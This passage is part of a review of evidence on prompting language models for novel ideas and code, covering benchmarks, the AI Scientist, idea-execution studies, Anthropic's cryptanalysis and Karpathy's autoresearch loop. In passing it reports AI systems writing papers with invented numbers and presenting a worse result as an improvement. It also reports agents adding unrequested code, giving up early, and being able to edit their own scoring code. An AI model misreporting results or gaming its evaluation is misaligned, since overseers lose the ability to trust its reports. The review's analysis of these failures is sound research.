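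|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | Plain | 36.4% | 1.64 | 0.509 | 1.40 |
| Combination | Evolved | 39.0% | 1.66 | 0.605 | 1.55 |
| Exploration | Plain | 23.5% | 0.63 | 0.168 | 0.72 |
| Exploration | Evolved | 26.6% | 0.69 | 0.178 | 0.67 |

The evolved prompts raised both correctness and average novelty, so a better prompt can improve one without sacrificing the other. But the last column, the creativity score divided by the share of working programs, shows that working programs became more novel only on combination tasks. On exploration tasks they became slightly less novel, and the rise in average novelty came from programs that failed.

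These gains also depended on a long search guided by a score, and typing "be creative" once provides neither. With the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, the evolved prompt raised the share of working programs on combination tasks from 9.2% to 10.8%, but average novelty fell from 1.56 to 1.53.

### How much changes with any rewording?

If a program starts to work after someone adds a novelty prompt, the request for novelty may not be the reason, because almost any change of wording alters some results. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, using ten models and two sets of programming problems. They changed each problem statement in three ways: removing one requirement, substituting vaguer words and names, and adding typing and formatting errors.

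On HumanEval, whose 164 problems each have only a short description, a missing requirement lowered the share of correct programs by an average of 11.8 percentage points. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 points and typing errors by 1.5. On 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, none of the changes lowered the average by more than one point. Contest problems repeat much of their information in the description, the list of constraints and the worked examples, so a model can recover what is missing from one part by reading another.

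With vaguer wording, Claude Sonnet 4's overall score on LiveCodeBench fell only from 51.1% to 49.9%, but more than a tenth of its results changed. It solved 52 problems that it had failed before and failed 64 that it had solved.

Akli and colleagues argue that precise wording sometimes leads a model to a wrong solution it has memorized. In one problem, a traveler has to visit every city on a road network by the shortest route. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path from the starting city. A model subtracted only the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. When the researchers deleted a line that limited the length of each road, the model used the right method. They think this limit and a warning elsewhere in the problem about large numbers had suggested the wrong method.

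That may be true of this case, but the totals suggest that much of the change was instability. Across the ten models, removing a requirement from LiveCodeBench problems repaired 294 programs and broke 387. Adding typing and formatting errors repaired 296 and broke 338 (calculated by subtraction from the published totals). These random errors don't systematically remove misleading hints, yet they repaired about as many programs as removing a requirement did.

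Akli and colleagues also point to problems that improved in several models. With vaguer wording, 69 of the 1,055 problems improved in two or more models, but about 58 would have done so if each model's improvements had fallen on problems at random. With a missing requirement, 27 problems improved in two or more models, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

A fair test of a novelty prompt on code would therefore compare it with several neutral rewordings as well as with the original request. The HumanEval results are more useful to someone writing a prompt, because most everyday requests are closer to HumanEval's short descriptions than to contest problems. Leaving out a requirement that appears only once also does significant harm to the result.

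### Asking for better code again and again

A request for "better" code is even vaguer, because the model has to decide what to improve. In *The highest quality codebase*, Gricha (2025) asked Claude 200 times to improve the quality of an app. The prompt told Claude to act as a principal engineer, and each pass started with no memory of the earlier ones.

The app grew from about 20,000 lines of code to 84,000, and from around 700 tests to 5,369. Claude kept the list of outside libraries short but instead wrote more than 20,000 lines of its own utilities, including a function that returns its input unchanged. It also neglected the most important tests, which checked that the whole app still worked. The app still worked afterward, but it had a few new bugs and no new features.

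On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, several readers blamed the prompt. It stated that the quality needed improving, which left Claude no option to find the code good enough. They suggested asking it to inspect the code and either improve it or report that no changes were needed. Another reader had got good results by asking Claude to shrink the code, use fewer libraries and keep the tests of the whole program passing. A programmer can measure all of these, unlike "quality". Others pointed out that 200 human contractors, each told to improve the same app, might also have made a mess of it.

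These objections are reasonable, but the experiment is still relevant because people do write vague prompts. It did not include a second run with one of the suggested prompts, which would have shown how much of the growth came from the wording and how much from the model's tendency to add code.

A programmer who joined the discussion had tried something similar about a year earlier, in January 2025, with a much smaller program. The programmer asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code to generate a million random whole numbers from 1 to 100,000 and find the difference between the smallest and the largest whose digits add up to 30. The first program was correct and ran in 657 milliseconds. The programmer then replied "write better code" four times.

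The successive versions ran 2.7, 5.1, 4.1 and about 100 times as fast as the original. The second crashed until the programmer fixed it. The last ran without changes but included a monitoring system and a decorated results table that the programmer hadn't asked for.

In a second attempt, the programmer defined "fully optimized" in detail and ruled out unnecessary code. Claude produced fast code much sooner this time, with a short first answer that was already 59 times as fast as the original program. But when the programmer demanded more optimization, Claude introduced a trick that added up a number's digits in hexadecimal (base 16) instead of decimal. For the number 16, which is "10" in hexadecimal, the trick gives 1 instead of 7. The mistake remained in the next two versions, and Claude corrected it only when the programmer pointed it out.

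The evaluation measured only speed, so it rewarded a fast program that gave wrong answers. A simple test would have caught the error. A list of a million random numbers almost always contains both 3,999 and 99,930, the smallest and largest candidates, so a correct program nearly always prints 95,931.

The requests also produced a useful suggestion. Claude's fastest versions relied on a tool that compiles Python code for speed, which the programmer had never used and considered adopting. The suggestion was original relative to what the programmer already knew, and it was valuable once someone had fixed the code around it.

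Each of these experiments followed one program through one sequence of prompts with one family of models. A single run can show that vague requests can lead to needless code, or that an optimized program can contain an error that its speed conceals. It cannot show how often either happens. It also cannot show that a detailed prompt causes more errors than a vague one, because the difference between the two sequences could be due to chance. Akli and colleagues' results are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

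### Asking for an interesting problem

In another informal test, in 2025, a contest programmer asked Claude 3.7 for "an original and interesting" Codeforces problem of medium difficulty. This short prompt produced a boring, easy problem. The programmer then had Claude write a longer prompt, which specified a hidden insight, several possible approaches and a satisfying solution.

The resulting problem was to split a row of delivery centers into consecutive groups, one for each truck, so that the busiest truck carries as little as possible. The programmer enjoyed it and had a moment of insight while solving it. But Claude had given the wrong answer to its own first example. For packages of 2, 8, 5, 1 and 9 and three trucks, it claimed a maximum load of 9, when the lowest possible is 10. The problem was new to the programmer, but a reader recognized it as a well-known one with a new story.

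The programmer then asked for a harder problem. Claude's next one was still too easy, and the one after that was too hard for Claude itself. Its proposed solution ignored the changes to the network that the problem required, and a reader doubted that any solution could meet the time limit. Claude had made the problem more novel by adding conditions without checking that anyone could still solve it. Wang and colleagues built this check into their exploration tasks.

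Claude 3.7 is now an old model. Newer models are much better at solving such problems, so they could check their inventions more reliably if someone asked them to or built the check into the process.

### What model help does to programmers' own ideas

A programmer who uses a model without asking for novelty gets its usual solution. If many programmers do this, their programs may become more alike. Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, tested this with 20 programmers, nearly all of them graduate students. Each completed two tasks with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4.1, and two without it. In each pair, one task called for an efficient algorithm and the other for the design of a small application.

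With Copilot, the programmers had the right approach in 32 of 40 solutions, compared with 18 of 40 without it. They handed in 35 programs that ran, compared with 19. The comparison somewhat overstates Copilot's benefit, because those who worked without it could not search the web or consult documentation, and many of them had a sound idea but could not remember the Python for it.

Copilot's effect on variety depended on the task. Saghi and colleagues measured how far apart in meaning the solutions to the same question were, excluding incorrect ones so that mistakes would not count as variety. Solutions written with Copilot were 44.9% closer together on algorithmic tasks. On design tasks they were 15% further apart, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The number of distinct ideas was about the same with and without Copilot, so on the algorithmic tasks the programmers using it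 had mostly chosen the same few ideas.

The narrowing on algorithmic tasks is statistically significant, but the evidence is limited because tasks were unevenly spread between the conditions and only two of the four algorithmic questions allowed a direct comparison. The narrowing may not be bad, either. These tasks set explicit limits on time or memory, and where one standard algorithm meets them best, it is better if more people use it. Similar solutions are more harmful when the best approach is unknown, or when many programs inherit the same faults from a shared method.

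The programs written with Copilot were also longer, averaging 75 lines against 46 for those written without it, and scored lower on an automatic index of maintainability. Some of this gap is probably because many of the unaided programs were unfinished.

Saghi and colleagues found that people used Copilot in different ways, but they did not test prompts for novelty. With Copilot, participants spent much less time generating ideas, and some pasted in the whole task and accepted the result. Others worked out an approach themselves and used Copilot to write or check the code. This second group had more moments of insight and produced more varied solutions. Participants chose how to work, though, so the more inventive programmers may have preferred to start with their own ideas.

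## Do ideas rated as novel hold up once they are carried out?

Most evaluations of models' ideas have only asked people, or other models, how good the ideas look, because trying out a research idea can take months. In the first large study to carry the ideas out, models' ideas scored higher than experts' ideas beforehand but slightly lower afterward. That study used a model from 2024, which had no chance to revise its ideas in light of the results. Newer systems that run experiments and adjust to the results have done much better, at least on problems where success can be measured automatically.

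### How experts rated the ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers to each write up one idea for a new way of prompting language models, for instance to make them less biased or better at mathematics. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Si also picked a second set from the same pool by hand.

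A model rewrote all the ideas in the same style to hide their source. In a small test, experts then guessed the source correctly only half the time. Seventy-nine researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, wrote 298 reviews, scoring ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. For novelty, human ideas averaged 4.84, model ideas chosen by the program 5.64, and model ideas chosen by hand 5.81. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Model ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance.

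The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When half of them picked out the best and worst quarter of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their novelty scores (0.73) and hardly at all with their feasibility scores (0.10). A reviewer may therefore like an idea without having thought much about whether anyone can carry it out.

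Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. In *NoveltyBench*, showing a model its earlier answers was enough to keep ten answers varied, but this evidently doesn't work for thousands. The count of 200 may be too low, because an idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8. With more earlier ideas, it becomes more likely that at least one will exceed that threshold by chance.

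### What happened when researchers carried them out

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from topics they preferred. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 a model idea, and they didn't know which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours writing the code, running the experiments and writing a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, then scored the papers and the code.

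| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for model ideas than for human ideas. The model ideas' novelty score fell by a full point, although the method had not changed.

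The human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects the differences could be due to chance. A test that counts every review as a separate data point finds the human ideas significantly better on everything in the table except novelty, but it overstates the certainty because reviews of the same project are not independent. The study is good evidence that the model ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that they ended up worse. Neither group did well, since an overall score of 4 on the reviewers' scale means rejection from a major conference.

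### Why the model ideas lost more

The changes researchers made while carrying out the ideas do not seem to explain the model ideas' losses. They made about as many changes to both kinds, 3.1 per model idea and 2.9 per human idea. For six model ideas and no human ideas, they replaced the planned expert or native-speaker judges with automatic scoring to save time and money, and at least one reviewer complained about it. When Si and colleagues left out those six projects, the model ideas' losses were slightly larger.

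A difference in effort is harder to rule out. People who carried out human ideas worked an average of 113 hours, and those who carried out model ideas worked 94. The model ideas may have been less promising and left less to do, or the people working on them may have tried less hard. Reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups (3.58 out of 5) and the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, so careless work is an unlikely cause. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished. All but one of the others cited personal reasons, but some may have found it easier to abandon a project that was going badly.

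Regression to the mean could also produce a fall. A high score usually includes some luck, so ideas chosen for their high scores will tend to score lower the next time. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, which removes most of this problem. But by chance, the model ideas that people carried out had scored above average in the first study, and the human ideas below average. The 24 model ideas carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for the program's 49 top choices and 5.57 for the 49 hand-picked ones. The 19 human ideas carried out had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for the full set.

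A rough correction is to measure each group's fall from the average of its full set. This shrinks the model ideas' extra loss of effectiveness from 1.83 points to between 1.0 and 1.1, depending on which full set of model ideas we use. Their extra loss of novelty hardly changes, going from 1.04 points to between 0.9 and 1.1. Chance in which ideas were drawn may therefore account for around two-fifths of the gap in effectiveness, but a substantial gap remains on both scores.

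The most plausible explanation for the rest is that reviewers of the proposals had to imagine the results and assumed they would be good. "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", one of them wrote about an idea from a model. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results. One gave a low score to a model-generated idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it hardly improved on a basic prompt that asked for empathy. Others pointed out missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had seldom mentioned.

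This doesn't fully explain why human ideas held up better, since reviewers had to imagine the results of those ideas too. Perhaps researchers who have watched many methods fail discard doubtful ideas before writing them down, while a model can produce a convincing proposal without that experience. Some of the model's plans were unrealistic, including one that relied on a dataset that does not exist.

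Ratings of the proposals were also of little use for choosing between ideas. The correlation between an idea's scores before and after it was carried out ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, depending on the score and the source of the idea. With so few projects and such noisy ratings, a modest real correlation could have gone unnoticed, but funding only the highest-rated proposals would have brought little benefit. All of the ideas concerned prompting methods, and all of the model ideas came from a single 2024 model, so the size of the gap may be different for other topics or models.

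### A program that tests its own ideas

A model can also try out its own ideas. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024; not the team that invented denial prompting) built a program that does this, starting from a small, working piece of research code called a template. One of the three templates trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare, another trains a network to draw simple shapes, and the third trains a network to do modular arithmetic.

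The program shows a language model the template and its earlier ideas and asks it to "come up with the next impactful and creative idea" that it can investigate with that code. The model describes an experiment and rates its own idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty, and is told to be "cautious and realistic". It then searches a database of papers to decide whether the idea is new. If it is, a coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs the experiment, retrying up to four times if the code crashes. After up to five rounds of experiments, the program writes a paper and a model reviews it.

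The counts below add up the results for the three templates. They include a few simple starter ideas that Lu and colleagues supplied.

| Model | Ideas | Judged novel by the model | Experiments completed | Papers completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 |

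The models rated 84% of the ideas as novel, and about 62% of those completed their experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated nearly every idea as novel but completed fewer experiments than DeepSeek Coder. Completing an experiment only means that the code ran. Some of the ideas for language models seemed to improve predictions because the code accidentally gave the network access to the text it was supposed to predict.

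An idea can also work for a different reason from the one the model gives. In the generated paper that Lu and colleagues examined most closely, Claude 3.5 Sonnet split a drawing network into one branch for the overall shape and another for fine detail. It rated the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty. On a dinosaur-shaped set of points, the error fell by 12.8%. But because of a mistake in the code, the detail branch never received the enlarged input it was designed for. Lu and colleagues suspect the network improved because the two branches had learned to divide the task in some other way. On another shape, the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper reported as a 3.3% improvement.

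They advised readers to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas and to check the code before trusting any result. That is a sensible way to use the program, but it leaves the most laborious work to people.

### What an independent test found

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the AI Scientist a small program for recommending films (6,260 characters of code) and asked it to reduce the energy that such programs use. They ran it on GPT-4o and supplied two starter ideas, and it added ten more.

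The program labelled all twelve ideas novel. At least four were already known, including the two starter ideas and micro-batching, a common technique in which a network learns from a few examples at a time. Beel and colleagues attribute these errors to the literature check, which matched keywords with little analysis of the papers' content. In earlier trials, the program had occasionally rejected an idea as not novel. The ratings for interestingness, feasibility and novelty had no apparent effect on what the program did next.

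Five of the ten ideas that GPT-4o added never ran, because the program could not fix its own coding errors. Two of these five, micro-batching and a hybrid of existing recommendation methods, were established techniques, so originality can't explain why they failed. The program was bad at changing the code, even though its first round of edits added an average of only 8% to the template.

Some of the experiments that did run were misleading. One starter idea was to save energy by adjusting how many times the program splits its data for testing. The program was supposed to try several numbers of splits, but it always used two and never reran the standard method for comparison. It still reported better accuracy than the standard method, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible because the technique can only save energy. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

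This was a small test, with one template, one dataset and a model from May 2024. It showed that a program asking for creative ideas can produce relabelled old ideas and broken code. It had no run with a plainer prompt, so it can't show whether the request for creativity caused either problem.

### What later systems changed

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) removed the need for a human-written template and added a tree search, in which the program writes several versions of an experiment, runs them, and builds on the one that performs best. Results guide the work at every stage, from the first rough trial to the final checks of which parts of a method matter.

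For *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), Lu, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers from this version of the program to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, high enough for likely acceptance, and the other two scored below that level. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had picked the most promising ideas, code and papers along the way, so one success in three is weak evidence of the program's average quality. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, and they still found underdeveloped ideas and incorrect implementations.

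The successful paper reported that its idea had not worked, which suited a workshop about the limits of deep learning. A failed idea can still lead to sound research if the experiment is good enough to reveal the failure and the paper reports it honestly. The 2024 program did not meet this standard when it presented a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as an improvement.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) presents the latest version, in which a modern coding agent carries out each step and checks its own work. Working alone, the system produced an optimization method that matched or beat CMA-ES, a well-established method, on five of seven simulated control tasks that were not used in training. Such a result is easier to trust than a high novelty rating because the new method was tested against a strong existing one on unfamiliar problems.

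Expert review can reject many claimed discoveries even after the code has run. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a partly automated program that turns ideas into experiments in code. The program produced 19 claimed discoveries, and experts judged that six met minimum standards of soundness and were at least a small step beyond existing work. With so few cases, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about an eighth to more than a half. Because the standards were low, the six discoveries may not be important.

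### How model ideas differ from published research

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (July 2026) compares collections of model ideas with the ideas behind published papers. The model ideas covered a narrower range and relied more on combining existing concepts, which fits the repetition that Si and colleagues found in 2024. Reviewers can still rate individual model ideas as more novel than human ones, because an unusual combination looks original on its own but less so beside twenty others built the same way.

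*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) reported a similar gap for two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Almost none of the approaches or research plans in human papers had a counterpart among the models' proposals. Covering more of the topics people work on did not help much. One method of generating proposals covered about twice as much of the human mix of topics as another, but matched barely more of the human ideas.

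A proposal that matches no human paper might still be excellent, and this is what someone who asks for novelty hopes to get. The comparison is also uneven, because published ideas have survived months of work and revision and a round of review, while the model proposals have not. These studies therefore measure the range of model ideas more than their value, and neither tests whether the unmatched proposals would work.

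### Ideas that change as the results come in

The strongest evidence in favor of models' ideas comes from systems that measure results as they work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents had to preserve most of the models' general abilities. They proposed training methods and data, trained the models and measured the effect on several public tests. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

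Selection alone can explain part of this success. If one idea in ten works, someone who carries out a single idea has a 10% chance of success, while an agent that tries 20 independent ideas has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. The model's ideas need not be better on average than a person's if the agent can try many of them and recognize the good ones.

A test can pass ideas that don't work. If it passes one in twenty of them, 20 attempts will yield on average two real successes and about one false one. An agent that keeps adjusting a method to raise its score can make this worse, because the method may end up fitting only the test. Chen and colleagues therefore tried the best methods on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements carried over.

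Chen and colleagues also gave some agents human ideas as a starting point, but this did not improve the results. They take this as a sign that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. It may also mean that the first idea matters less when an agent can test and replace it. In the study by Si and colleagues, the people who carried out an idea were not allowed to change the method even after seeing it fail, so the results depended on the first idea.

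*TasteVal* (2026) measures the skill of choosing what to test next separately from coding. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. A model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every participant. Twenty-four experts did the same job with the same limits on time and computing power. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, so it needed less than half as much to get equally far. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

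*TasteVal* tests whether a model can detect that an approach is failing and use the remaining budget on something better. A novelty rating leaves out this skill, and a model that writes a single proposal has no chance to use it. However, *TasteVal* does not score originality, and a sequence of ordinary experiments could do very well on it.

Feedback is unlikely to be the only reason for the contrast with the earlier study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much weaker than the models of 2026, and a current model might write proposals that hold up better without seeing any results. Repeating the execution study with a current model, once with fixed ideas and once with permission to revise them, would show how much the newer model and the chance to revise each contribute. The successes of 2026 also come from problems with a score that a computer can calculate. Many requests for an "interesting" idea have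 no such score, and an agent learns little from repeated attempts if it cannot tell whether they worked.

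## When does pressing a model for a new result pay off?

Pressing a model for something new has helped most clearly on problems where any correct answer would be new and someone can check whether an answer is correct, such as proving an open conjecture or writing a faster version of an existing program. Even a very low success rate can be acceptable on these problems, because the check removes the failures. It is less clear how much the wording of the request contributes, since the people who pressed hardest also gave their models much more time and computing power.

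### Five messages and a billion tokens

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of pressing a model for a new result. Researchers at the company used Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms they did not specialize in.

One target was AES, the most widely used block cipher. With a 128-bit key, it scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate how secure the full cipher is. A researcher built software that let Claude propose hypotheses and test them in experiments, and asked Claude to improve on the best known attack.

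Claude at first treated this as impossible. After its early runs it wrote that it had found nothing because "there's nothing easy to find". The researcher then sent five messages, which are quoted here in part with their original spelling and grammar:

| Situation | From the researcher's message |
|---|---|
| Claude had called improvement impossible | "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" |
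| Claude had new ideas, but only for six rounds | "the whole point is to find something better than existing approaches" |
| A few hours later, Claude was looking for simple attacks | "we want to find new attacks" |
| The next morning, Claude wanted to switch to another cipher | "we need to find something that worth publishing" |
| That night, as encouragement | "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" |

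The first message had the most visible effect. Claude rewrote its own set-up to include an instruction to search for genuinely novel ideas, in effect a novelty prompt. It then found some new ideas for six-round AES, and the researcher moved it on to seven rounds.

Claude found the idea behind the new attack three days after the last message and spent a few more days refining it. By then it had written a billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher's five messages, as published, total fewer than a hundred words.

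The attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best, depending on how one measures running time. It does not endanger anyone's data, because it doesn't work on all ten rounds and an attacker would need the encrypted versions of about 2^105 chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect.

For the same reason, nobody can test the attack by running it. Claude took about a week to produce it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning the relevant cryptography, checking the argument and preparing the paper.

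The other main result was much easier to check. HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Claude found an attack that halves the effective size of its keys. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and again cost roughly $100,000. The researchers could run it from start to finish because it is practical against the smallest version of HAWK. Anthropic is also fairly confident in a later attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA. Anyone can pick a random key, run that attack and see within hours whether it recovers the key.

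The HAWK work also raises doubts about how much the urging mattered for AES. The person in charge of the HAWK work mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but a second agent's attempt was enough to make it work.

### Do models give up too soon?

In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, the blogger Goedecke argues that models give up early because they underestimate their own abilities. In his view, models became able to solve long-standing problems before they had learned that they could. When asked to solve a famous open problem, a model replies that the problem is too hard and doesn't try.

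Goedecke compares this with simpler tasks. Older models asked to count to a hundred would write the first ten numbers and then skip to the end. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks one at a time, ten disks take 1,023 moves. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote that listing them all was impossible, although a language model can produce text that long.

He advises users to keep repeating that the hard problem is the goal and to reject easier substitutes. He expects this to become less necessary as reports of AI discoveries enter the training data.

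If Goedecke is right, better checking cannot solve this problem, because a test can reject a bad program but is no use when a model declines to try.

But encouragement can help only if the model already has the ability, as one of his own examples suggests. After he used a tool that removes a model's tendency to refuse, a small Qwen model attempted the puzzle with eight disks but failed about halfway through.

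The AES case fits Goedecke's argument but is weak evidence for it. Anthropic describes no control run in which Claude received the same number of neutral messages, such as "continue". Besides encouraging Claude, the researcher's messages clarified the task by setting the target at seven rounds and ruling out a switch to another cipher. Each message also kept Claude working on the hard problem, so persistence and computing power increased along with the encouragement. An early run that stopped after finding nothing easy is a poor comparison for one that lasted days and used hundreds of millions of tokens.

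Selection weakens the evidence further. The two attacks were the strongest Anthropic had found. It also mentions smaller improvements on several other algorithms, but names no target where the same method found nothing. The programmer Willison (2026) made a similar point about OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from the summer of 2026, noting that OpenAI had not said how many other problems its model had tried and failed to solve.

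A fair test would give a model the same problems and the same number of tokens in every run, with encouraging messages in half the runs and neutral ones in the rest. It would also count false claims of success, because a user who refuses to accept failure may get an invented result. Epoch AI says in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that it hopes to run related experiments that copy the techniques behind recent discoveries. Its standard test gives a model four runs at each open problem, with up to a million output tokens per run. Claude's work on AES used 250 times the maximum for all four runs, so a realistic test of long-term persistence would be expensive.

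### A loop that keeps only what works

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got very different results from two ways of asking AI agents for improvements. In early 2026 he gave them the open-ended task of improving nanochat, his program for training a small language model cheaply. He wrote that February that he had "basically failed", according to gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take*, a retelling of the online discussion. Neither of the two set-ups he tried had worked.

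Several of his examples were changes that look like improvements until someone considers the side effects. A compiler setting might make training 1% faster but add 30 minutes of preparation, and he did not trust a model to notice. Removing a step that keeps some numbers at high precision saves time and memory, but only a controlled experiment can show whether it harms the result. In another case, Claude Opus named 12 as the best value for a setting when its own table clearly showed that 20 was better.

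Yuchen Jin, who had started the discussion, had more success with the same program. Claude Opus 4.6 worked overnight and made several small changes that cut the training time by 1.7%, from 174.42 to 171.40 minutes. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 made better use of the hardware but lowered the quality of the trained model.

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, which gives an agent a much narrower task. Low, in *karpathy/autoresearch*, describes the loop:

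1. The agent reads its instructions and looks at the current state of the code.
2. It edits one file, which contains the code for training a small language model.
3. The program trains the model for five minutes.
4. Code in a separate file measures the loss, which is how badly the trained model predicts a set of test text.
5. If the loss has fallen, the agent saves the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

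The agent then keeps repeating this process without asking for help. Because training time is fixed at five minutes, a change can lower the loss either by making the program faster, so that the model trains on more text, or by helping the model learn more from the same text.

The loop measures loss in bits per byte:

bits per byte = L / (N × ln 2).

Here L is the total loss over the test text, in units based on natural logarithms, and N is the length of the text in bytes. Measuring loss per byte prevents a program from improving its score just by splitting the text into more tokens. For example, suppose a text of 1,000 bytes has a total loss of 700. If the program splits the text into 250 tokens, the average loss per token is 2.8. If it splits the text into 500 tokens with the same total loss, the average drops to 1.4. The loss in bits per byte is 1.01 in both cases.

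*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. The codebase was small, with only 630 lines of training code. When Karpathy applied the same changes to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried autoresearch on his company's data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

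Only about 3% of Karpathy's experiments produced a change worth keeping. That rate would be terrible if a person had to review every idea, but here a failed experiment takes five minutes of computing and leaves the code as it was. Gricha's 200 requests for better code quality had no filter to discard bad changes, and the app ended up four times as large.

Some useless changes may still have passed by chance. If one in a hundred useless changes did, about seven of the 20 that passed would be worthless. The gain on the larger model is still good evidence that the changes help as a group.

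### Is the loop more than tuning?

Critics objected that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, methods AI companies have used for years to adjust models automatically. Low calls the experiment "a glorified hyperparameter tuning run" because most of the agent's changes adjusted numerical settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step.

Karpathy replied that older methods were far weaker. They mostly relied on random variation or evolutionary search, while his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. Low also sees a difference, because ordinary tuning searches through settings that someone has listed in advance, while this agent can redesign the whole model.

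These replies address what the agent could do rather than what it did, which was the objection. To settle the matter, one could give an ordinary tuning program the same 700 five-minute runs and compare the two sets of changes on the larger model. The reported results alone are better evidence that an agent can find useful improvements than that it can find original ones. Someone who just wants a faster program may not care whether the improvements are original.

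Relying on one number has other risks. The loss doesn't measure readability, so a change that adds fifty lines for a tiny gain would pass the check unless the instructions forbid it. Low was also surprised that only the instructions discouraged cheating, since the agent could have removed the time limit or altered the code that measures the loss. The instructions were apparently enough for Claude in this case, but it would be safer to keep the measurement code where the agent cannot edit it.

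### Four thousand open problems

The largest example comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, announcing results from an unreleased model, and posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted and fully solved about 6%.

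Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent. On average, a result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. So in most cases, nobody had to keep urging the model on. This is consistent with Goedecke's expectation that the need for encouragement will fade, but also with the possibility that encouragement never mattered much.

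OpenAI did not publish the prompts for most of the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the prompts included a request for novelty. Such a request may have been unnecessary, because a correct proof of an open problem is always new. Similarly, the request to beat the best known attack on AES specified what the result should differ from and how good it had to be, which an instruction to "be original" does not.

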